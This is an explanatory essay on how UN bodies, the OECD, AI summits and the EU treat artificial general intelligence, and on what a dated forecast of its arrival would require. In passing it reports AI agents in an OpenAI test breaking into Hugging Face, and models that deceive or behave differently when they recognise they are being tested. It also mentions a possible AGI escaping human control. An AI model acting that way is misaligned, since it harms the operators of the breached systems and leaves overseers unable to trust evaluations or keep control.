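# Artificial General Intelligence in International Policy Forums, and What a Forecast of Its Arrival Would Require

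## What is being forecast, and which bodies discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people at all or almost all mental work. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone will build it, and when. Governments joined the discussion later. Since 2023 they have held a series of international summits on advanced AI, commissioned a scientific report that is now in its second edition, and set up an expert panel at the United Nations. Officials who follow this work hear claims that AGI will arrive in anywhere from a few years to many decades. These claims are hard to compare, partly because people use "AGI" to mean different things and partly because they mix up several kinds of statement about the future.

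### General-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

Whether an AI system is narrow or general-purpose depends on how many kinds of task it can do, not on how well it does them. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives chess programs and the ranking of web search results as examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May, also treats self-driving cars as narrow. General-purpose AI can do a wide variety of tasks, or people can adapt it to do them. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and plays chess badly is general-purpose, while a program that only plays chess is narrow even if it beats every grandmaster.

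General-purpose AI exists today, and its definition is fairly easy to meet. Bengio and colleagues include even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks like designing peptides.

The term AGI adds a standard of performance. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as solving problems, making decisions and thinking creatively, but not physical work. The general-purpose systems of late 2025 were too uneven to meet this standard. They answered doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists did, but they miscounted objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could make them fail a whole task. An AGI in this sense would have few or no such weaknesses. Rival definitions differ over which tasks count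 and which people the system must match.

Superintelligence would exceed the most capable people across most or all tasks. An AGI might do the work of a competent tax lawyer and a competent chemist, while a superintelligence would outdo the best living tax lawyer and the best living chemist. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it excels at only one game. Bengio and colleagues define AGI in their glossary but have no entry for superintelligence.

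### One statement about 2030 in three forms

If an adviser tells a minister only that in 2030 AI will do software work that takes an engineer several days, the minister cannot tell how sure the adviser is or what the claim is based on.

As a projection, the statement is conditional. Bengio and colleagues write that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems will by 2030 complete well-scoped software tasks that take engineers multiple days. In the research they used, from before December 2025, AI systems completed tasks of about 30 minutes roughly 80% of the time, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. Seven doublings would take about four years and turn 30 minutes into 64 hours, or eight working days. Someone who makes a projection like this vouches for the calculation but takes no position on whether the doubling will continue.

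A forecaster has to judge whether the trend will hold and state the event precisely enough for others to check it. For example, a forecaster might say, "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2030 an AI system will complete at least 80% of the tasks in a named test, each of which takes a skilled engineer two days or more." (The 60% is invented.) The resolution criteria set out in writing how to decide whether the event has happened, and who decides. One outcome cannot prove a 60% forecast right or wrong, but over many forecasts, about six in ten of the events to which a forecaster gave 60% should occur. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Bengio and colleagues report some real forecasts. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled generalist forecasters, experts gave a 50% chance that AI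 models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics questions.

A scenario describes a possible world without giving its probability: "In 2030, software firms hand AI systems projects of several days. Engineers set the goal and review the result. Developers got this far by finding ways for the systems to learn on the job." A planner can ask what a labour ministry would need in that world without believing that it is the most likely one. The OECD (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. Bengio and colleagues reprinted all four as plausible, while noting that experts hardly agree on which is most likely. In the fastest one, AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks by 2030, which comes close to the definition of AGI in the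 same volume. Including that scenario does not make it an official forecast of AGI by 2030, nor does having four scenarios mean that each has a 25% chance.

### The median, the early tail and the chance of "never"

The date of AGI's arrival is unknown, so a full forecast requires a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single probability. The distribution divides 100% of the probability among all the years in which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. *T* is the year of arrival, and *F(t)* is the chance that *T* is no later than year *t*. As *t* increases, *F(t)* can only rise or stay level.

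The median is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%. The early tail is the probability on the nearest years, for instance *F*(2030). The chance of "never" is whatever remains after the forecaster has counted every future year. None of these numbers fixes the other two, as three imaginary forecasters show:

| Forecaster | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
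| A | 5% | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

All three forecasts have a median of 2040, but B gives AGI five times the probability of arriving by 2030 that A does. For a government that needs four years to build an emergency response, that difference matters far more than the shared median. Under C, unlike A and B, it is quite likely that AGI will never arrive, which matters for any large investment that pays off only if it does.

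The wording of the question can also change the date. Asked when AGI will arrive, *assuming that it arrives at all*, C would answer 2035, because C gives arrival a total probability of 60% and half of that has accumulated by the end of 2035. This is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if some other event occurs. Someone who compared C's conditional 2035 with A's unconditional 2040 would conclude that C is more confident that AGI is coming, when C is actually less confident.

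A single date cannot express every forecast. A forecaster who gives "never" a probability above 50% has no median date, and any nonzero chance of "never" leaves the average date undefined, which is one reason to report medians. Surveys that stop at a fixed year, such as 2100, add another ambiguity because the remaining probability covers both "after 2100" and "never".

### Who negotiates, who advises and who makes law

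A sentence that diplomats agreed on is evidence of what governments could accept, whereas one from a panel of scientists is evidence of those scientists' views and does not bind any government.

All UN member states sit in the General Assembly, where they negotiate resolutions on subjects such as AI. These resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding. In 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology, and committed in it to creating a scientific body on AI. Delegations that want broad support for a text tend to drop words that a few others reject, so the absence of "AGI" from a resolution may reflect a compromise over wording rather than a view about the technology.

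The AI summits also produce negotiated texts. Governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in India in 2026. The declarations from these meetings are voluntary. AI100 is a study in which an international committee of experts reviews the field every five years. In the 2026 edition, the committee found that the declarations have neither legal force nor normative effect, according to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("A five-year cycle of talks on AI safety has brought no progress"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that relied on the Japanese daily Yomiuri. The lack of legal force is hard to dispute. The claim that the declarations have no normative effect goes too far, at least as reported second-hand, because the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International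 AI Safety Report, which has since been published.

That report is advice, and the countries and organisations behind it did not approve the text. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had what Bengio and colleagues call "full discretion" over the content. It makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, or of the governments that supported it.

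The UN has its own advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established by resolution on 26 August 2025. Governments negotiated the panel's mandate, but its findings are those of independent scientists from all five UN regions. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva a few days later. Its next annual report is to inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. Bengio co-chairs this panel as well, so any agreement between it and the International AI Safety Report is not wholly independent confirmation.

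Late in 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He cannot establish such a framework without the states' agreement.

The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are mostly high-income democracies. Their governments adopted a Recommendation on AI, a political commitment without legal force. OECD staff and outside experts also publish analysis, such as the four scenarios for 2030. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of governments founded in 2020 to support the responsible use of AI, now works as part of the OECD. Its abbreviation can be confusing because many papers, including the Singapore Consensus, use the same letters for general-purpose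 AI.

The European Union can make law. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt it. The AI Act binds companies that sell or use AI in the EU. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A speech by a commissioner or a resolution of the Parliament has less force than the Act or the Code.

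National legislatures also make law, but their committees mostly prepare it. A committee hears witnesses, publishes findings and may draft or amend a bill, which the full legislature passes or rejects. A committee's report gives the view of the members who backed it, while a hearing transcript records the views of whoever was speaking. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, testified before the US Congress in late 2026 (noted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*), the record showed what Huang was willing to say, not what Congress believed.

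### The state of AI in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Progress remains uneven. By Anthropic's own figures, its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but only 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 53.9%. One user, Mowshowitz, had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Businesses are turning to the strongest models. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar found that weekly requests to these models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests per user rose 1.4-fold. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own,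 have also caused harm outside the laboratory. Over the summer, agents in a test that OpenAI had started broke into the online platform Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, as Global Issues reported in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). According to Smith's summary, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), the AI100 committee concluded that even five years ago few people had expected AI to be where it is now, and if the pace holds, the next five years should surprise us just as much.

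## What United Nations documents say about general AI

The most direct statement about AGI from UN circles came in a May 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former officials. Nine experts wrote in it that AGI might well arrive within the decade. The report is available in several languages, including Dutch (UNCPGA, *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, 2025). No government approved it, and the texts that governments negotiated deal mostly with AI as it exists now.

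### What governments and their advisers wrote in 2024

In October 2023 the UN formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed three years earlier. Its members served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents what they called a "majority consensus", and they did not expect any member to endorse every point. In the United Nations press release of 19 September, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), officials presented the report as a blueprint for reducing the risks of AI and sharing its potential.

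The General Assembly's resolutions, which governments negotiate, carry more political weight. *Future of AGI*, a slide presentation by Jerome Glenn, head of the futures research organisation The Millennium Project, mentions two. The United States initiated one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China initiated the other, on international cooperation to build AI capacity. Neither title mentions AGI, and Glenn commented that managing AGI should come next.

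Glenn also chaired the group of nine experts. Their terms of reference contain the same complaint about a longer list of texts, including the advisory body's recommendations, the Global Digital Compact and the two resolutions. According to the terms, all of these had concentrated on narrower forms of AI. People who want a separate process for AGI have a reason to stress such a gap. The Compact does, however, contain wording that covers AGI without naming it, which delegates who disagree completely about AGI could all accept. Governments recognised that the "pace and power of emerging technologies" were creating new possibilities, in a passage that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) later quoted.

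### Who issued the warning of May 2025

David Wood, a writer on future technology, explained in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) that the Council of Presidents consists of all former presidents of the UN General Assembly and dates from 1992. It is not a UN organ in which states take decisions, though its name suggests one. Wood compared it to Britain's House of Lords, but the comparison overstates its role, since the Lords can amend and delay bills, while former Assembly presidents have no vote on a resolution.

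Some newspapers and websites attributed the experts' warning to the United Nations itself. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* begins "The United Nations has warned", and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* reports that the UN had "issued a cautionary statement". Both outlets also named the Council, but a reader would have thought that the UN or its members had taken a position on AGI, which they had not. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) records that the nine experts reported to the Council and that their report then went to the President of the General Assembly, but receiving a report does not mean adopting it.

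The Council had invited Glenn to South Korea in the autumn of 2024 to speak about the UN's role in the transition to AGI, according to Glenn's *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024). The Council's Seoul Declaration that year called for an expert panel on AGI, and Glenn became the chair. The other members included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Lan Xue, who chairs a Chinese national committee on AI governance, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who invests in AGI safety.

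They were well qualified, but their terms of reference required them to concentrate on AGI rather than on today's systems and to emphasise the urgency of dealing with it. The terms also stated that many AGI experts believed AGI could arrive within one to five years. A minister reading the report therefore cannot assume that its urgent tone reflects a conclusion that nine people reached independently from the evidence.

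### The evidence for "within this decade"

The panel acknowledged that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, but reported that all nine of its members believed it might well be developed within the decade. This statement gives no probability, so a member who put the chance at 15% and one who put it at 80% could both have signed it. The members' unanimity adds little evidence that AGI will arrive that soon, because the Council had looked for specialists in AGI, and people who think AGI is very far off seldom specialise in its governance.

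The panel's sources give the claim little support. The panel cited a paper by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, as its source for the statement that industry leaders and experts expect AGI within the decade. Such measurements may support a projection, but they do not show what leaders and experts expect. The panel relied on the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the recent pace of progress. It supported the prospect of faster progress with a paper from the research group Forethought on whether automating AI research could cause an explosion in AI capabilities. Other references concern deceptive behaviour in current models, which is relevant to how dangerous AGI might be but has little to do with when it might arrive.

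Glenn's slides give more of the reasoning, citing "scaling laws", the size of the investment (about ten times that of the Manhattan Project, by Glenn's estimate) and the fall in expert estimates from decades to single-digit years. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more computing power and data. Using them to predict a date for AGI also requires working out how small the errors must be before a system can do most human work, which the slides don't do. The investment shows how hard companies are trying. For expert estimates, the slides quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in March 2025 that AGI would emerge in the next five or ten years. That range extends to 2035, well past the end of the decade.

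The panel's case for early action is stronger than its forecast. The panel argued that AGI may appear before the end of the decade and that national and international governance systems take years to build, so work on them should begin immediately. This argument holds even if AGI is unlikely by 2030, as long as the chance is more than negligible and the preparations are slow. But how much a government should spend on those preparations depends heavily on whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

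The panel asked for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, which would consider four proposals:

- A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give member states early warning.
- An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
- A framework convention would set risk levels, each with its own response, from technical standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest work.
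- A study would examine whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model but thought AGI much harder to govern than nuclear energy.

These proposals differ greatly in how much they depend on a forecast. An observatory would be useful whether AGI is near or far, because it would gather evidence on that question. A convention with risk levels could tie its duties to what systems can do, so that the duties take effect when a system reaches a set capability and negotiators don't have to agree on a year. Certification faces a more basic obstacle, because someone would have to establish that a system does what its makers intend and does not deceive its examiners. The UN's scientific panel listed both as unsolved problems a year later.

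In May 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a short review for the Council of Presidents, still listed a request for a special session of the General Assembly among the points for discussion, so the Assembly had apparently not agreed to one by then. The list also includes a draft treaty on AI and AGI, a "Committee of the Willing" to prepare the study of an agency, and model laws under which countries could license AGI.

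### How the target moved in a year

Glenn's review also divides AGI into three stages. In the early stage, systems equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. Glenn noted that some people think this has already happened. In the middle stage, which he thought could come in two to five years, a system can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly. The last stage is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

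The stages make it hard to decide whether the 2025 forecast has come true. In the summary of their report, the nine experts described AGI almost exactly as Glenn now describes the early stage. In the introduction they used a stricter definition, systems that match or exceed people in *most* cognitive tasks. According to the terms of reference, there is no agreed definition, but the document then describes a system that can learn, alter its own code and act autonomously on many new problems. A supporter could claim today that the forecast was right under the first description, but no system yet meets the last. The panel wrote no resolution criteria that would settle the matter.

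The 2026 estimate of "two to five years" is for the self-improving system of the middle stage, and Glenn says some people already consider the early stage complete. An official comparing the two documents might also misread this estimate as a small adjustment to the "within five years" in Glenn's 2025 slides.

### A scientific report with no date

The mandate of the UN's scientific panel, General Assembly resolution 79/325, is much firmer than that of the Council's nine experts and limits the panel's work to the non-military domain. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and wrote their first report in about a month and a half, according to the co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. She was speaking at the launch on 1 July 2026, which is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*.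 The members state in a disclaimer that they serve in a personal capacity and that the report does not represent the UN's views.

The members mention AGI when they define AI. They observe that the meaning of "AI" has shifted over the years, from symbolic programs through machine learning to agents and "sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". They do not define the last two terms. The term AGI does not appear in section 3.1, which covers the science of AI and where it may be heading, or in chapter 4, which covers the gaps in the evidence.

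In Section 3.1, the panel says it expects larger models and the first agents that handle real tasks in the short term. In the medium term, it expects systems that understand cause and effect, networks of agents, and robots with AI built in. In the long term, it expects self-organising and self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel does not say which years these periods cover or how likely any of these developments are. It also expects "established governance frameworks" in the medium term, which depend on what governments decide, so the list mixes technical expectations with political hopes.

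The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes self-improving AI as "long-term" without giving years, while Glenn puts it two to five years away. At the launch, Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, described how AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement. He said some people in companies thought this might be 18 months or two years off, but called himself agnostic. Readers of section 3.1 cannot tell whether the panel disagrees with these estimates, because "long-term" could mean 2029 or 2060.

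The panel's most specific statement about the pace of progress is in its executive summary. According to one study it cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and the panel says that if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This projection is loose because the range of rates is wide. Over two years, task length would grow about elevenfold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four. A system that handles one-hour tasks today would then handle tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of work, at the faster one. The panel does not say which rate it finds more credible.

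The panel does report dated forecasts about the economy. It cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters in which the median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, and 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. It also describes a model of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. This is close to describing an economy with AGI. The panel could have reported surveys about AGI's arrival in the same way, without endorsing any of them.

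Chapter 4 gives no sign that the panel plans to do so. The panel's examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs, biological weapons, environmental costs and the effectiveness of regulation, but not when AI might match people across most tasks. At the launch, however, Bengio remarked that economists often disagree about jobs and growth because they have different pictures of where AI is going. The panel planned briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety. Its first brief, later in 2026, dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

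### What the consensus rule does to claims about the future

The Preliminary Report represents what the panel's members call a "broad consensus", which does not require every member to agree with every point. Ressa explained that when 40 people have to agree, they end up near the middle of their views, not at the alarming end. The more they disputed a finding, the more evidence and bargaining it took to include it. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern.

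Such a rule works well for measurements. Members can check that the top score on a test rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and they can agree to print that figure even if they draw different lessons from it. The rule works less well for forecasts, which members cannot check and on which honest experts may differ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose the panel's 40 members each gave a probability of AGI by 2030, and ten said 2%, twenty said 10% and ten said 50% (these numbers are invented). The ten at 50% would reject the sentence "AGI by 2030 is unlikely", and the ten at 2% might feel that "AGI may arrive by 2030" overstates the chance. All of them could accept that capabilities are improving quickly and that the future is uncertain. That statement would be true, but a government reading it would not learn that a quarter of the panel put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% and another quarter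 put it at 2%.

Silence about AGI in a consensus text does not mean that the members think it is remote. Not everything in such a text is a cautious minimum, either. Ressa told journalists that the report contained the minimum on which all the members agreed, but the disclaimer allows members to disagree with individual points. A sentence can pass because the doubters had more important things to argue about. The panel makes a bold claim when it says that the field is advancing "ultimately" towards self-improving systems, but it gives no probability and does not say who disagreed.

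The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus, which leaves room for a better method. The panel could ask each member for a probability, under a written definition, and publish all the answers without names. Members would not have to endorse each other's numbers, and readers would see the outlying estimates as well as the middle ones. The panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027, would be an obvious place to try this.

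### The evidence dilemma

The panel says governments cannot simply wait for better knowledge because they face an "evidence dilemma", an idea it took from the International AI Safety Report. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but AI develops faster than researchers can study it, so by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

Research on how AI affects jobs lags behind the technology because, as Bengio pointed out, such studies take a year or two and the systems keep improving in the meantime. The results available in July 2026 also conflicted. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. A labour ministry that waits for researchers to resolve this conflict will learn the effects of systems that companies have already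 replaced.

Measuring the systems themselves is also hard. Developers hold most of the information and decide how much to share. Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests. On other tests, they score so high that the results no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. They may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to tougher tests, research into how models work internally, and monitoring after release.

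With these remedies, governments would know more about the present. Forecasting AGI is harder, since the only conclusive evidence that it was coming in a given year would be its arrival. That is a good reason not to require proof before any preparation begins. But early action takes money and diplomatic effort, some of which would be wasted if progress stalled. To decide how much preparation is justified, governments need at least a rough probability, which the scientific panel left out.

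### Geneva and the argument over what comes first

Nearly 4,000 people registered for or joined the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to its Estonian co-chair. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres drew on the scientific panel's report to warn that AI is advancing faster than institutions can adapt, that a few companies and countries control it, and that it is making truth harder to tell from falsehood. He called for common safety standards, protection of human rights, help for countries that lack AI capacity, and openness about AI's environmental costs.

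He did not use the term AGI. He warned that this might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines live together, but did not say how long it had. He was more exact about electricity, saying that data centres could consume more of it by 2030 than all but five countries do. He later called for governments to set up a multilateral framework by 2027, without predicting when AGI would arrive.

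Whether AGI should have its own place on the UN's agenda is disputed. Glenn's May 2026 review includes remarks that he attributes to Bengio, who regretted that the scientific panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio reportedly said that most members worried far more about current harms, inequality, concentrated power, human rights, the environment and the Global South, and that both members with industry ties and ordinary academics resisted more hypothetical subjects. These remarks are second-hand and predate the panel's published report, which covers more than they suggest. Bengio reportedly predicted that the panel would mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow, but the report discusses loss of control by name in several places.

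Many governments share the majority's priorities. Bengio recalled that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. They have reason to ask, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share 10%. The UN's trade and development body counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. El Salvador's co-chair told the Geneva meeting that real participation takes skills, infrastructure and financing, as well as a place in the discussions.

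Failures of existing AI can also be deadly. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned a note about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A health minister there can act on this problem today and has a clear idea of what a solution would look like. The minister gets less help if the Assembly spends its limited time on a system that may never exist.

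Those who want AGI on the agenda today reply that its harms may be irreversible. If an AGI escapes human control, nobody may be able to withdraw it as they could a bad translation tool. They also object that an AI agenda built around current systems will always be out of date. The report for the Council of Presidents lists inequality and concentrated power among the dangers of AGI, because whoever owned such systems could dominate research and industry worldwide.

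Bengio drew a similar connection at the launch in July. If AI capabilities level off soon, he argued, other countries will catch up fairly quickly and the gap between countries will matter less. If progress continues at an exponential rate, the gap will probably widen, along with differences in economic and military power. On this view, a country that cares mainly about the AI divide still needs to know how likely continued exponential progress is. The two camps disagree less about which outcomes would be bad than about whether such progress is likely enough to deserve scarce diplomatic time now. None of the UN's documents gives a probability for it.

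Spending on AI capacity would help with both concerns. The scientific panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without that expertise cannot check a claim that AGI is two years away, or fifty, and must take the word of the companies and countries that build the systems.

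## What the OECD, the summits, the EU and national committees say

Officials outside the UN use the term AGI more freely, though they rarely say when they expect it. One exception is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, who told a budget conference in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Other bodies either discussed AGI without reaching a common view or wrote rules that don't require one.

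### A divided expert group at the OECD

In 2023 the OECD convened an Expert Group on AI Futures to look beyond current systems. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. Russell later joined the nine experts of the UN Council of Presidents.

The members began with a survey of 131 possible benefits, risks and policy responses. According to the OECD's summary of their September 2023 meeting, they scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for how much like-minded governments could do about it. The importance score combined the size of an impact with its probability, so readers cannot recover the probability from it. An 8 might mean a likely, moderate harm or an unlikely catastrophe. Members also noted that the survey covered AI's impact much more than its speed. OECD staff replied that they would later run "super forecasting"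 exercises on time horizons.

AGI came up throughout the 25 June 2024 meeting of the group, which by then had more than 65 members. In its summary, the OECD described AGI as machines with human-level or greater intelligence across a broad spectrum of contexts. Several members wanted the group to ask how governments should prepare if AGI arrived "by 2027 or sooner", as some experts and industry leaders had predicted. The members were proposing a hypothetical based on those predictions, so the date is not an OECD forecast.

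Their colleagues disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent concept, whether anyone could build it, and how. Several thought it already received too much attention from people predicting doom or utopia. One argued that narrower systems could cause tremendous problems without ever reaching AGI, and that big technology companies often promote the subject to attract funding. Another wanted to start with the risks best supported by evidence. Another suggestion was to study "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and the rest do not, so that language models become much stronger but still make things up. The uneven progress since then fits that kind of scenario better than doom or utopia.

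The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the member who raised 2027 worked for a company that would benefit from the excitement, or whether the member who blamed big companies had inside knowledge.

At the same meeting Rafał Kierzenkowski, who works on foresight at the OECD, announced a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind. Experts would give probabilities for future developments, and the OECD would compare them with the answers of "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record who need not know much about AI. None of the UN documents describes anything comparable. But the exercise's questions concerned the benefits and risks that the group had already listed. A government can't work out when AGI will arrive from, for example, the probability that AI will worsen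 surveillance, because much weaker systems could do the same harm.

### Summit language and the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments wrote about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That autumn the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of "advanced AI systems". Both terms refer to the strongest systems at the time, so what they cover changes as the technology improves. Like the wording of the Global Digital Compact, they suited governments that disagreed about AGI, and no event would oblige a signatory to declare that AGI had arrived.

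The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes three broad paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. It does not say how likely each path is. This range excludes very little, so a finance ministry could cite it in support of almost any budget. But it does give the ministry a good reason to reject a plan that works on only one of the three paths.

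### A law that works without a forecast

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models but does not forecast AGI. It sets extra requirements for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because regulators cannot easily establish this for every model, the Act presumes it when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) to train the model.

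Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, and would just cross the line.

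The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission may also designate a smaller model or change the threshold. Developers of models in this class must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to existing models and do not depend on when or whether AGI arrives.

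The OECD's June 2024 summary noted that outside experts had called such thresholds arbitrary and warned of unintended consequences, and the OECD later opened a public consultation on the question. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that better training techniques and designs have made models more efficient. If developers can reach the same ability with half the computation, an equally risky model may fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission therefore has to keep adjusting the threshold, but it can do so by examining current models, which is far easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

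### AGI in the Commission's investment plan

Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the Commission did rely on an expectation about AGI, writing that the trend towards more complex models would continue, with the next generation "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". It did not say who expected this, on what evidence, or by what year. The word "towards" also makes the sentence almost impossible to refute, since any improvement could count as a step towards AGI.

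The sentence introduces a proposal for AI gigafactories. Each would hold more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, compared with at most 25,000 in the best supercomputers of the EU's existing "AI factories". The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five of them. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) objected in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the plan turned speculation by technology executives into policy.

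Their criticism applies to the sentence about AGI more than to the whole plan. The Commission also wanted secure supply chains and less dependence on foreign technology, and those aims make sense even if AGI is fifty years away. The size of the facilities is harder to defend on those grounds alone. The Commission designed them for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, which are worth training only if making models larger keeps bringing enough benefit. Shrishak and Birhane also counted the Commission's own generative AI project, at about €7 million over three years, among the costs of hype. But an office's reasons for buying a writing assistant, good or bad, need not depend on any view about AGI.

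### Von der Leyen's "next year"

In 2025, von der Leyen first attributed to others the expectation that AI would soon approach human reasoning, then presented it as the Commission's own. In February, she told the Paris summit that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Three months later, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

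In that speech, on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen argued for a more flexible budget. The EU had fixed 90% of its spending in advance, under a plan designed in 2019 and 2020, and its flexible instruments amounted to less than 4%. She cited AI to show how quickly such plans go out of date, and concluded that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle.

That conclusion doesn't depend on her date of "next year". If informed opinion about AI can shift by more than twenty years during one budget period, a rigid budget is a bad idea, whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026, in 2040 or never.

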